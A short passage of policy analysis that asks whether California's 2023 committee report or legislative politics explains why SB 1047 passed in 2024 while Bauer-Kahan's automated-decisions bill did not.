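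Committee reports are also an unreliable guide to what legislators do. California's report, one of the 18, came out in 2023. In 2024 the state's legislature passed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 but not Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions. That outcome fits the distraction argument better than anything in the reports, but opposition from business could also explain it. To choose between the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how legislators spent the last weeks of the session and whether anyone gave up Bauer-Kahan's bill to save Wiener's.
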